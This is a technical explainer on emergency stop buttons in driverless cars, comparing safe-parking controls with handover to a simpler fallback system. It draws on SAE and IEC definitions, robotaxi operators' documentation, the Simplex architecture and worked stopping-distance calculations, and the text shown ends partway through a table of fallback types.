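# Emergency stop buttons in driverless cars: safe parking or handing control to a simpler system

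## The parts of a driverless car that a stop button can act on

In a driverless car, computers do the steering and braking and choose a path through traffic, with no human driver. Passengers may still need the car to stop before the destination because someone has fallen ill, there is smoke in the cabin, or the car's driving frightens them. An emergency stop button lets them request this, but cars with the same red button can respond very differently when a passenger presses it.

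Suppose someone presses the stop button while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, on a city street. In one design, the computers that were already driving keep driving. They drop the old destination, look for somewhere to stop, perhaps a gap at the kerb beyond the next junction, then signal, drive there and park. In the other design, those computers no longer make the driving decisions. A simpler controller takes over the brakes, and usually the steering, and stops the car. In the simplest version, the car stops in its current lane.

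A *safe-parking button* is a passenger control that signals the automated driving system to end the trip by choosing a stopping place and driving to it. A *fallback button* is a passenger control that hands all decisions from the main driving software to a *fallback system*, a simpler, separate controller, with or without its own sensors, whose only job is to stop the car. The two designs differ in whether the main driving software still makes any decisions after the press. Neither definition specifies how hard the car brakes. A car can park within seconds of a safe-parking press if there is a free space alongside, and a fallback system can brake gently.

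### From the sensors to the brakes

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sets out the standard vocabulary, including the familiar "levels" of automation. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task has six parts: steering; speeding up and slowing down; watching the surroundings and preparing a response; carrying out the response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes whether, when and where to travel, which SAE treats as strategic choices for the user or the company that dispatches the car.

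Most descriptions of such a system divide its work into a sequence of stages. Perception software uses raw measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners to identify features of the road, such as lane edges, vehicles, cyclists and free kerb space. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. Motion control software converts the path into steering angles and braking demands, and actuators turn the wheels and press the brakes. The sequence repeats many times a second.

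Some developers replace several of these stages with one trained network that turns sensor data almost directly into a path. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that such an end-to-end model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. It still has to detect the cyclist, for example. Without a separate planner, a stop button's request to park would have to enter as an input that the network has learned to act on.

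A button's signal can enter this chain at three places.

A safe-parking button gives the planner a new goal. The planner stops looking for a route to the old address and starts looking for an acceptable place to end the trip, while everything else runs as before. In SAE's terms this is a strategic change, like editing the drop-off point, and the passenger takes no part in the driving task itself. The car keeps all its abilities and faults, so if perception has missed a lorry, the path to the kerb won't take account of it.

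The signal can instead operate a selector ahead of the actuators, which lets through only one set of steering and braking commands. Pressing the button switches the selector from the main software to the fallback system. The main software may well keep computing paths, but its commands no longer reach the wheels. This is a fallback button, and what the car can do next depends on how much the fallback system can sense and steer.

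The signal can instead go directly to the brakes as a demand for a certain deceleration. This has the advantage that very few parts have to work for it to succeed, but the brakes can't keep the car in its lane. If the ADS continues to steer, the passenger has overridden one of the six parts of the driving task, and the car makes a *stop in lane*, a controlled stop on its current path without pulling over. If nothing steers, the car goes wherever its front wheels point, so on a bend it leaves the lane. A direct brake command that also shuts out the main software is the simplest kind of fallback button. One that leaves the ADS steering is a hybrid, and it lacks the independence of a true fallback button because the steering still depends on the software that the passenger may distrust.

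SAE International briefly discusses an emergency control for passengers in cars with no provision for a human driver. Passengers may be able to demand a stop by, for example, pulling a lever. The ADS would then either bring the car to a minimal risk condition, if there is somewhere like an adjacent shoulder, or stop it in its path. The ADS stays in charge in both cases, so the lever is a safe-parking control that falls back on stopping in lane.

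### Fallback, and the last resort behind it

In J3016, "fallback" means a response, which is easy to confuse with the word's other use as a name for a piece of equipment. The response is needed when a failure prevents the ADS from driving normally, or when the car leaves its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed the ADS for). At Level 3 a human must be ready to respond, while at Level 4, the level claimed for driverless taxis, the ADS must respond alone. In the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, fallback for a car that cannot finish its trip means carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition.

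The *minimal risk condition* (MRC) is the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when a trip cannot or should not continue. The UN's 2026 text on automated driving calls it the "mitigated risk condition". The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that takes the car from its present motion to that state. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car in a city centre that has a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and then summons help. During the manoeuvre, the ADS may limit the car's speed or range of movement, which engineers call limp-home mode.

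A failure can be so severe that the ADS cannot perform even the fallback manoeuvre, for instance when backup power fails after main power, or when the computers are down. The vehicle may then rely on what SAE calls a *failure mitigation strategy*, a function of the vehicle, expressly not of the ADS, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. SAE does not count this as fallback or as reaching an MRC, and leaves it outside the scope of its taxonomy.

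A passenger's fallback button fits neither category well. It resembles failure mitigation in that something other than the main driving software stops the car, but the ADS may be working perfectly when a passenger removes it from the decisions. SAE's definition of fallback includes only two triggers, system failure and departure from the design domain. It is also unclear whether a separate fallback system is part of the ADS. Brettin and colleagues found that the standards and research they compared disagree about who performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. They decided that any capable system could perform it, whether the ADS or a dedicated subsystem, which is the more workable reading for a car with a fallback button.

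Stopping in lane is also ambiguous. SAE allows an MRC to be a stop in the current travel path, and *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a paper from an industry consortium, notes that such a stop can come from either ADS fallback or failure mitigation. A bystander could not tell which had happened. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this makes the definition nearly circular. If the MRC is whatever state a given ADS can reach, an ADS that can only stop in its lane always achieves it.

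The post proposes separating the *attainable* condition, the best that this ADS can do now, from the *expected* one, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on the ADS. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the ADS can do. The expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, because the car could physically get there, so an ADS that stops in the lane has failed, even if nobody is to blame.

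By that test, a fallback system that can only stop in its lane will fall short of the expected condition when a passenger presses the button in a working car beside an empty shoulder. The builder has deliberately accepted a worse stopping place so that the fallback doesn't depend on the main software. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the emergency is a failure of the main software.

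None of these terms implies that the car is safe. A minimal risk manoeuvre is intended to achieve low risk, but Brettin and colleagues say it can be unsafe. They distinguish the MRC from a "safe state", which has no unreasonable risk, because even the least risky option available may carry unreasonable risk. They also hold that a manoeuvre which stops the car without analysing its surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, which would rule out a blind brake command. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions the strategy could be considered unsafe. A passenger's stop button that triggered the same braking would create the same problem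 for the vehicle behind.

### The factory emergency stop

Most people's idea of an emergency stop comes from industrial machines, where a red mushroom-shaped button brings everything to a standstill. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* page summarises:

- Category 0: power goes off immediately.
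- Category 1: the machine stops in a controlled way, and power goes off once it has stopped.
- Category 2: the machine stops in a controlled way, and power stays on.

In the British edition, BSI's *BS EN 60204-1:2018* (2018), an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1 unless cutting the power would create additional risks. In that case the machine may keep its power after stopping, as in category 2, provided that something monitors the standstill and safely removes power if the machine doesn't stay still. Category 2 is otherwise for ordinary pauses. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, describes a robot that stops this way when a worker steps into its area and may resume by itself once the worker has left. A driverless car does much the same when it waits for a pedestrian at a crossing.

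Category 0 is a poor model for a moving car. *The Latest on Emergency Stops*, from Automation World, explains that motion in a category 0 stop continues until friction overcomes inertia, and a car has a lot of inertia and is designed to have very little friction. If rolling resistance is about 1% of the car's weight, a car that loses both drive and brakes at 50 km/h on a flat road will roll for most of a kilometre. According to Control Design, high-inertia loads generally stop sooner with powered braking than with the power cut. Factory practice has also moved towards powered braking. The American machinery standard, NFPA 79, allowed only category 0 emergency stops until its 2002 revision added category 1.

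A car that is slowing down must still steer to stay in its lane, and it needs brake lights and hazard flashers so that traffic behind can see it. After the stop it needs power for those flashers and for any voice link to *remote assistance*, the fleet operator's staff who can talk to passengers, advise the car and authorise it to move again. So even category 1 is right only for the car's propulsion. SAE International outlines a sequence for a Level 4 car that switches off the propulsion and turns on the hazard lamps. The exception for machines that must keep their power comes closest to what a car requires.

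Other parts of the factory rule transfer better. BSI requires that a single human action start the emergency stop, and that the command then hold until someone resets it by hand at the device where it began. The reset must only permit a restart, not trigger one. Engineers call a stop that holds until it is reset a *latched stop*. Without a latch, a car might pull over at a passenger's request, detect no fault, and drive off again.

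The standard also requires an emergency stop to override all other functions in all modes, and to halt the hazardous motion as quickly as practicable *without creating other hazards*. These two requirements rarely conflict on a lathe, but they do on a road. A fallback button satisfies the override requirement almost literally, but may leave the car standing in traffic. A safe-parking button overrides only the destination and keeps the car moving for longer, but it has a better chance of stopping the car somewhere that creates no new hazard. Machine designers have met a smaller version of this problem with radio-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if the signal drops out. The same standard notes that such a machine may first have to reach a predetermined state.

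### Three questions to ask of any stop

A designer can decide separately who chooses the stopping place, which computer carries out the stop, and who may end it, though arguments about stop buttons tend to treat these as a single decision.

The ADS can choose where the car stops, as it does with a safe-parking button. Remote assistance might also choose the place, or the passenger might pick from options on a screen. With a button that only triggers a fallback, the stopping place depends on the car's speed, its lane and how hard it brakes, rather than on a deliberate choice.

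The place where a car stops does not show which computer carried out the stop. A fallback system could, in principle, drive to a spot that the main software had chosen before the button was pressed. The main software's current errors would then no longer affect the passenger, but its earlier ones still could. An ADS can also simply stop the car in its lane, as in SAE's lever example.

Who may end the stop is the least settled part of button designs. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes a supervisor, who notices trouble and steps in without being prompted, from a decider, who responds when the machine requests a decision or an approval. A passenger who presses the button acts as a supervisor but has no duty to keep watch. A remote employee who approves the car's request to set off again is a decider and, on Koopman's account, bears real responsibility for that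 decision.

The factory rule would let whoever is next to the button reset it. According to Kröger and Brettin's *Automated vehicles* (2026), European rules for fully automated vehicles instead let a car leave its MRC only after its own self-checks, an on-board operator or a remote operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. That works for a dirty sensor, but if a passenger pressed the button, a self-check can find every component in order without establishing anything about why the passenger wanted to stop.

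## Buttons that ask the driving system to park safely

When a passenger presses a safe-parking button, the car has to pull over and park as it does at the end of every trip, but with little time to prepare and no spot chosen in advance. *Context aware stopping for autonomous vehicles* (Dyer, Torres and colleagues, 2022), a patent owned by Google's robotaxi company Waymo, gives the fullest public description of how a car might do this, from the button press to the kerb. A patent describes only what its owner wants to protect, so Waymo's cars may work differently today, but any car with this kind of button has to go through much the same steps.

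### Registering the request

The main button in the patent changes with the state of the trip. It is inactive until the car is ready to leave, then becomes a "GO" button, and changes to "PULL OVER" once the car is moving. Pressing the inactive button does not affect the car's movement, but the car may respond with a light or a sound so the passenger knows the press registered and the car will not act on it.

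Feedback matters more in an emergency, when a passenger who notices no change may keep pressing the button or try the door. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), a short paper of industry recommendations, suggests a spoken announcement or immediate slowing. Passengers can feel the car slow even if they can't see a screen. Slowing also helps the car park, because at 30 km/h it can still turn into a gap that it would overshoot at 50 km/h.

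The passenger can also make the request from their phone. In the patent, the phone sends it to the car over Bluetooth or through the company's servers, though the server route is less reliable in a tunnel.

The car then has to decide how to respond to the press, and Dyer and colleagues make this depend on the stage of the trip. If the car has only just left the pickup point, it stops where it is, because the passenger may have left a bag on the pavement. In the middle of the trip, it looks for the nearest place to pull over. Near the destination (they suggest the last 100 metres or the last minute), the car may already be turning into a parking space, in which case it ignores the press and keeps parking. This is sensible if the passenger is merely impatient but less so if they have just seen a cyclist in the space, and the button sends the same signal in both cases.

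### Finding places and choosing between them

In Waymo's patent, the car finds possible stopping places on a detailed map that already has "pull over spots" marked on it. These include shoulders, parking spaces, car parks and other places where the car may legally stop for a while. The car compares the marked spots with what its sensors detect and discards any that another vehicle occupies.

A car can also use its sensors to search for a place to stop while it is moving. *WATonoBus* (2023) describes an autonomous shuttle whose software scans up to 20 metres ahead as the shuttle approaches a bus stop. It picks one safe point and sends it to the decision-making software, which passes it to the path planner. This range suits a shuttle approaching a known stop. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in about a second and a half, so it would need to look much further ahead or rely on the map for places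 it can't see yet.

The car can't safely reach some unoccupied stopping places. For emergency stops on expressways, *Clothoid Curve-based Emergency-Stopping Path Planning with Adaptive Potential Field for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) requires a stopping point that gives the car enough distance and time to brake. It also divides the surrounding road into four regions and rules out the two with the higher collision risk.

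The patent's rule for choosing among the rest is to take the first available spot along the route. This is easy to implement, but it treats a space beside fast traffic the same as one in a quiet side street. Brettin and colleagues argue that minimising risk requires a calculation of the potential risk in the current surroundings. The usual way to do this in planning software is a cost function, which gives each place a number and picks the lowest. A simple one might be:

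C = u × d/100 + 2L + 4E + 2R

Here *d* is the distance in metres the car travels before stopping, and *u* is the urgency, which sets how much each extra metre matters. The other terms run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). *L* is 0 if stopping there is legal and 1 if it is clearly illegal. *E* is the car's exposure to moving traffic. *R* is 0 if passengers can step straight onto the pavement and 1 if they would have to step into traffic. The weights are invented for this example, and the operators' public guides don't give theirs.

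Suppose the car is on a city street and can stop in its own lane, in a loading bay where parking is restricted and a lorry leaves little room to open the doors, or in an empty parking bay around the next corner.

| Place | d | L | E | R | C if u = 1 | C if u = 3 | C if u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane | 40 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.4 | 9.2 | **12.0** |
| Loading bay | 100 m | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.0 | **6.0** | 13.0 |
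| Parking bay | 300 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | **3.0** | 9.0 | 30.0 |

At low urgency, the car drives to the parking bay. It switches to the loading bay once the urgency *u* passes 1.5, and stops in the lane once *u* passes about 8.3. The passenger never sees this number, and a single button doesn't convey it, since the press is the same whether the passenger feels sick or the seat is on fire. The designer has to fix the urgency in advance, provide a separate control for the worst cases, or have someone ask the passenger. Sensors in the cabin might also supply it. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium notes that a car able to detect a hazard in its own cabin could start a stop in its path when warranted.

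The weight on exposure should depend on the road. Kröger and Brettin point out that stopping on a highway is riskier than stopping in a slower environment because the traffic is moving much faster than the stationary car. They consider the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop, though not always an acceptable one. If the exposure weight in the example rises from 4 to 12, the urgency at which stopping in the lane becomes preferable to the loading bay rises from about 8.3 to about 18. A reasonable system might therefore stop in its lane on a city street but keep driving on a motorway after the same button press.

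The software's treatment of legality also affects where the car stops. The formula gives unlawful spots a penalty that a serious emergency can outweigh. If the map contains only lawful spots, the software never considers the loading bay. The car then drives 300 metres in mild cases but stops in the lane once *u* passes about 3.1, which can leave it in traffic beside a usable loading bay. It would probably be better to limit the car to lawful spots for ordinary drop-offs and relax that limit after an emergency request.

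Whether passengers have room to get out depends on the car as well as the street. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), the doors of its robotaxi open only on the kerb side at roadside pickup and drop-off points. A space with a wall against that side would score badly for a Zoox even if the other side were clear.

Sometimes the car can't find a free place to park. In the patent, pressing the button can reset the destination to the car's location at the time, and the car may then try a nearby street or drive around the block and return. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that it could loop continuously, and a Waymo has circled a car park with a passenger inside. Their suggested time limit is around five minutes, after which the car stops on a shoulder if possible, or otherwise in the lane nearest the edge of the road. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about four kilometres in that time. A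 passenger who feels sick could tolerate the delay, but it would be too long in a cabin fire.

For those cases, the patent has a separate emergency stop button, possibly under a flip-up cover, that stops the car quickly. Both buttons send their signals to the same computing device. In the patent's example, this is the autonomous driving computer, so the emergency button signals that computer to stop more abruptly rather than handing control to a fallback system.

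### Driving there and staying there

To pull over, the car must drive at the edge of the road, which its software is normally designed to prevent. The expressway paper, *Clothoid Curve-based Emergency-Stopping Path Planning with Adaptive Potential Field for Autonomous Vehicles*, uses a common planning method called an artificial potential field, in which obstacles and road edges push the planned path away. If a neighbouring vehicle merges without warning, its field pushes the car towards the road edge, the edge's field pushes it back, and the car's heading swings badly from side to side. To prevent this, the method opens a gap in the edge's field and steers the car through it to the stopping point. The path is a clothoid, a curve that tightens gradually, like the path a car follows when the driver turns the wheel at a steady rate.

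Other traffic is harder to deal with. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) includes a proof that a car will cross several lanes and stop at a target on the shoulder without any collision, provided that all the other vehicles hold constant speeds. Drivers change speed, however, especially when a car ahead starts changing lanes towards the shoulder. Another result, for a system that can switch to a collision-avoiding controller, relies on a different assumption about the surroundings. It also rules out collisions, but doesn't guarantee that the car reaches the shoulder.

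That is the right priority, but it means the car cannot guarantee its passenger a particular place to stop. It has to keep scoring the alternatives while it drives, because another vehicle may take the space or not let it in. It should also switch only when another place scores better by some margin, or it could keep alternating between two places with nearly equal scores.

Once the car has stopped, it has to stay in place and be visible. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests the car could turn on its hazard lamps and stay where it is until someone such as the fleet operator authorises it to move. It could also warn passengers, by text or audio, that vehicles may be passing close by. For a long wait, the consortium says the car should be able to hold itself still even if it loses power. A parking brake that stays locked without electricity would make this possible.

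### Industry advice on where to stop and what to fit

The same 2019 paper contains the clearest published rule for whether a car should pull over or stop in its lane. The rule is for driverless taxis, in emergencies such as a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence between passengers, an earthquake or a collapsing bridge. When someone presses the button, the car should first look for an "immediately-available" place that minimises risk and lies outside the active lanes. If it finds none, it should make a controlled stop in its current path. It should keep monitoring its surroundings throughout.

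Like SAE's lever, the recommended feature is a safe-parking control even when the car stops in the middle of the road, because the driving system can still adjust its braking for the vehicle behind.

The rule sets the urgency in the cost function high, but the paper gives no figure for "immediately". The loading bay in the example is 100 metres away, or about seven seconds at 50 km/h without slowing. Engineers could disagree about whether that is close enough to count as immediate and still follow the recommendation. Even so, the rule would stop the car much sooner than a five-minute search would. Because the rule can leave a car in live traffic, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium also advises designers to protect the button against misuse. It leaves open whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop after they have started one.

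A year later, AVSC (2020), the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, issued a best practice on what it calls passenger-initiated emergency trip interruption. It defines two features:

- A *passenger-initiated emergency stop* (PES) lets a passenger send a command that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop because of what the passenger perceives as an emergency. Fleet staff may restart the vehicle afterwards.
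- A *passenger-initiated emergency call* (PEC) lets a passenger contact fleet staff for support in such an emergency. The staff can then direct the vehicle to take a suitable action, such as changing its route or pulling over.

AVSC recommends that every fleet-managed Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle have a stop feature, a call button or both. This is weaker than the 2019 paper's recommendation that every driverless taxi have a stop feature. A car with only a call button satisfies AVSC's recommendation, but its passengers can stop it only if the connection works and a staff member agrees.

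The AVSC definition of an emergency stop doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop or which computer should stop it. A "controlled stop" could end at the kerb or in the lane, and either the ADS or a separate fallback system could carry it out. A manufacturer can therefore follow the best practice with either a safe-parking button or a fallback button.

In WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Edward Straub, AVSC's executive director, explained that passengers may need to interrupt a trip for reasons unrelated to how well the car is driving. This is the best argument for safe parking, because if someone has collapsed in the back seat and the software is working, taking control away from it only gives the passenger a worse driver. Straub also compared the features to the stop and call buttons in a lift, whose passengers don't control the car but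 can stop it or ask for help. The comparison fits the passenger's role, but a car that stops in traffic can be hit from behind, unlike a lift that stops between floors.

The best practice also calls for emergency features to be noticeably different from ordinary trip changes, such as a new route, so that passengers can tell which control is for emergencies, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Even when passengers can tell the controls apart, the emergency one often doesn't make current robotaxis do anything different.

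### What robotaxi services offer now

Waymo passengers can tap "Pull over" in the phone app or under the cabin preferences on the car's screen. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, the car then finds a safe spot to stop unless the passenger cancels the request, and Support may call in to check that everything is all right. Waymo doesn't say which computer handles the request. It would be reasonable to guess that it is the Waymo Driver, the company's name for its driving system, because an older help page says the Waymo Driver is programmed to pull over, or to stop in the road if it determines that to be the safest course. But that passage is about stops in general and doesn't mention the button. Waymo also doesn't say what happens if the car can't find a safe spot after a passenger's request.

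Tesla has the most complicated set of controls. Its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, has a physical STOP button between the ceiling lights and a "Pull Over" option on the touchscreen and in the app. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the STOP button makes an immediate request to pull over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to Support. Whichever control the passenger uses, the car should stop at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway. The guide is inconsistent about when to use the STOP button. Tesla reserves it for emergencies in one place, but in another lists it among the ways to end a ride when the situation is not immediately dangerous.

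To make a Cybercab stop in its lane, a passenger has to pull the door lever all the way up, which mechanically releases the door. The car then ends the trip and stops as soon as it safely can, though at high speeds it might start to pull over instead. This arrangement is odd because a passenger who wants the quickest stop has to open a door on a moving car. Tesla recommends a full pull for imminent danger, or if the ride doesn't stop after a pull-over request. A light pull doesn't affect the ride.

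Tesla's earlier robotaxi service, which used its Model Y, had a "Stop in Lane" button for the safety monitor, a Tesla employee riding in the car. Passengers had only Pull Over and Support, according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*. Teslarati reported that on a ride in Austin, the monitor pressed "Stop in Lane" after the car seemed to have trouble with a delivery truck that was parking in front of it. Tesla evidently considered an in-lane stop useful in such cases and gave that option to a trained observer.

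It is unclear whether the Cybercab's door lever is a fallback button. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), written for the Model Y service, says that opening a cabin door or unbuckling a passenger's seatbelt makes the car leave Autonomous Mode and park. If the Cybercab works the same way, pulling the lever might stop the main driving software from making decisions. But a car that can respond to the lever by pulling over at high speed must still have a system that can find the roadside and steer to it. That could be the main software or a very capable fallback system, and Tesla doesn't disclose which.

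When a passenger presses "Pull Over" on the touchscreen in a car from Zoox, which Amazon owns, Zoox Support staff talk to the riders over the car's audio system to confirm the request. The car will "then" pull over at the earliest and safest opportunity, which may not be immediately. The wording suggests that the car waits for the confirmation, though it could begin looking for a place during the conversation. The more prominent control, the Emergency Call Button above the seats, is an emergency call in AVSC's terms, because it only calls Support, whose staff can ask the car to pull over.

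Zoox also comes closest to saying whether the ADS stays in charge during the pull-over. It tells police in its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) that only its remote operators or its staff at the scene can disengage autonomous mode. If that holds for every control in the cabin, a passenger can't take control away from the ADS, and the ADS must be in charge of the pull-over, though Zoox doesn't explain this to its riders.

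There is no comparable rider or responder guide for Baidu's Apollo Go, the large Chinese service, so it is unclear how its cars respond to a passenger's stop request or which computer handles it. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, a 2026 survey of what passengers can do when a robotaxi ride goes wrong, covers the controls of Waymo, Tesla and Zoox but not Apollo Go's. It mentions a system malfunction that left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road in Wuhan, but no passenger started those stops.

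Other buttons also have labels that don't make their function clear. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, has a red "SOS/Stop" button above the seats of the vehicles in its test service. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* says that pressing it connects the passenger to the control centre and that the safety driver will also help, but it doesn't say whether or how the button stops the vehicle.

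### What the button depends on

All these pull-over controls appear to leave the main driving system in charge, although only Zoox's documents come close to confirming this. If so, the same system that was driving before the button was pressed must correctly accept the request, perceive a suitable place to stop, and plan a path to it.

Perception is the most worrying of these, because a passenger may press the button when the car has missed something. Engadget reports that Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, and that Waymo issued a recall after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets. Suppose a passenger sees floodwater that the car has missed and taps "Pull over". The request contains no information about the water, so the planner may give its best score to a kerb space on the far side of it.

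Asking a car to pull over can be dangerous after a collision. When a Tesla robotaxi detects a collision, it should stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. If it is still moving afterward, Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* tells passengers to tap "Pull Over". But a car that is still moving may well have failed to detect the collision, so the passenger would be asking it to steer across the road without having identified what it hit. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

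Planning can fail even when perception is good. A planner that has trouble with a blocked street or a confusing junction may well be able to park on request, since finding a kerb is often easier than finishing the trip. But if the fault is in how the car changes lanes, a request to pull over may require the manoeuvre the car performs badly.

The system may also never act on the request. The touchscreen may freeze, the phone may lose its signal, or the software may ignore the button, as it does by design near the end of a trip in Waymo's patent. In the worst case, the software has shut down. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch, according to Engadget, that this sometimes happens to the company's software and causes a sudden, dangerous stop. No planner would then be running to act on a pull-over request, and the car would stop wherever it was.

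A time limit, like the five minutes in Waymo's patent, helps if the planner is working but can't find a place to park. But in the patent, the same computers that drive the car also enforce the limit, so the limit doesn't help if they have stopped processing the request.

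## Buttons that hand the car to a simpler fallback system

If a car's main computers have stopped responding, a stop button has to bypass them. A fallback button does this by switching the brakes, and usually the steering, to a separate controller. This controller drives much worse than the software it replaces, and the usual argument for trusting it anyway comes from the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s so that engineers could use advanced control software without endangering the machine it controlled.

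### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has two controllers and a switch. One controller is capable but too complicated to verify, meaning that engineers can't show by proof or thorough testing that it always meets a stated requirement. The other is crude but simple enough to verify. The switch normally lets the capable controller's commands through. A monitor checks the machine many times a second, and if the capable controller is about to take the machine into a state from which the simple one couldn't recover, the switch hands control to the simple one.

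A simple fallback lets engineers use a more capable controller that they can't fully verify. However badly that controller behaves, the machine stays safe as long as the simple controller, the monitor and the switch all work, so engineers need to verify those three parts.

A driverless car's fallback system has simpler software than the main system and a simpler requirement to meet. Engineers can test a controller against a short requirement such as "Stop within 25 metres from 50 km/h on a dry road, without leaving the lane". Nobody can prove that a program drives well through a city, because nobody can write down precisely what that means.

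The idea works less well on the road than in the laboratory. A typical laboratory demonstration balances a pole on a moving cart, where a few numbers describe the machine's whole state and sensors measure them well. The state of a car in traffic also includes the positions of everyone else on the road. The monitor needs these positions, and it may have to get them from the same perception software whose mistakes it is supposed to catch.

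A passenger's button adds a second way to trigger the switch to the simple controller. The monitor switches while the simple controller can still handle the situation, but a passenger can't tell whether it can and may press the button when it can't.

### When the fallback can still stop the car

The states from which the simple controller can still stop safely make up its *recoverable set*. For a real car this set depends on speed, steering angle, road surface and surrounding traffic, but a version with one dimension already explains most of what matters. Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v* towards something stationary at a distance *d*. After the press, a delay *τ* passes before the brakes bite, and the car then slows at a constant rate *b*. It covers *vτ* during the delay and *v*²/(2*b*) while braking, so it stops in time if

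d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b)

At 50 km/h, *v* is 13.9 metres per second. With a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 6.9 metres before it starts to slow and 16.1 metres while braking, or 23 metres in total. If a lorry is standing 30 metres ahead, the car is inside the recoverable set and stops with 7 metres to spare, but at 20 metres it is outside the set and hits the lorry at about 22 km/h. The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so at 100 km/h the car needs about 78 metres to stop, more than three times as much.

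The condition is less strict when the vehicle ahead is moving, because that vehicle also needs distance to stop. If it is travelling at 50 km/h and suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², it covers another 12 metres before stopping, so an 11-metre gap is enough.

Traffic behind limits how hard the driverless car can brake. Suppose a car is following 15 metres back, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to the brake lights, then brakes at 6 m/s². The driverless car can't brake harder than about 4.4 m/s² without being hit. If the stationary lorry is 40 metres ahead, the driverless car has to brake at 2.9 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it, and any rate between the two limits avoids both collisions. If the lorry is only 25 metres ahead, the minimum rises to 5.3 m/s², and no braking rate avoids both.

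### How the button limits driving before anyone presses it

A passenger may press the button at any moment, so the main driving software must always leave the fallback system a way to stop safely. In practice, the main software's planner would have to reject any path that takes the car out of the recoverable set, even briefly, and even if the main software could handle the situation itself.

This affects the car's speed on every trip, even though most passengers will never press the button. Suppose a parked van blocks the view beyond 20 metres, and the planner assumes that something stationary may be just out of sight. With the fallback from the example, the car has to slow to about 46 km/h. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², perhaps because its designers wanted to protect passengers and following traffic, the car has to slow to about 34 km/h.

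The limits also apply to following distance. A car can't control how closely other drivers follow it, but it can leave more room in front when someone is close behind. This widens the range of braking rates that avoid both hitting the car ahead and being hit from behind.

The planner can't judge whether a stopping place is acceptable from the stopping distance alone. If a fallback always takes 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, there is a stretch of road before every level crossing where pressing the button would leave the car on the tracks. Driving more slowly moves that stretch but doesn't remove it. The fallback needs to be able to vary how hard it brakes. Suppose the crossing is 10 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, so that some part of the car is over the crossing for 15 metres of its travel. At 50 km/h, braking at 3 m/s² takes the car 16 metres further than braking at 6 m/s², so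 a fallback that can do either can always stop the car on one side of the crossing or the other, though only just.

Brettin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to cars that rely on a remote driver. In their example, a driverless car reaches a construction site its software can't handle, and a remote operator drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, neither the operator nor the software can bring the car to a proper stop. They propose that the car operate only where a dedicated system can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The equivalent rule for a car with a fallback button would keep it out of any road layout the fallback can't handle, even if the main software can. That could exclude a large part of a city if the fallback is very simple.

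The Simplex guarantee depends on what the main software can detect. If the software misses a cyclist ahead, it may calculate that the condition is met when it isn't. The fallback's braking would probably still reduce the speed of any collision, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Four kinds of fallback

Fallback systems differ most in what they can still sense and steer after the changeover.

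| Fallback | What it senses after the changeover | How it steers | What it takes from the main software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second computer with its own sensors | The surroundings | Along a path it plans itself, perhaps to the shoulder | Ideally nothing |
| Stored stopping path | The car's own motion | Along the stored path | The whole path, with any errors in it |
| Braking in lane with an obstacle check | The distance to whatever is ahead, and perhaps lane markings | Within the lane, or not at all | Little or nothing |
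| Electronics-free stop | Nothing | Holds the steering wheel at its last angle | The braking rate |

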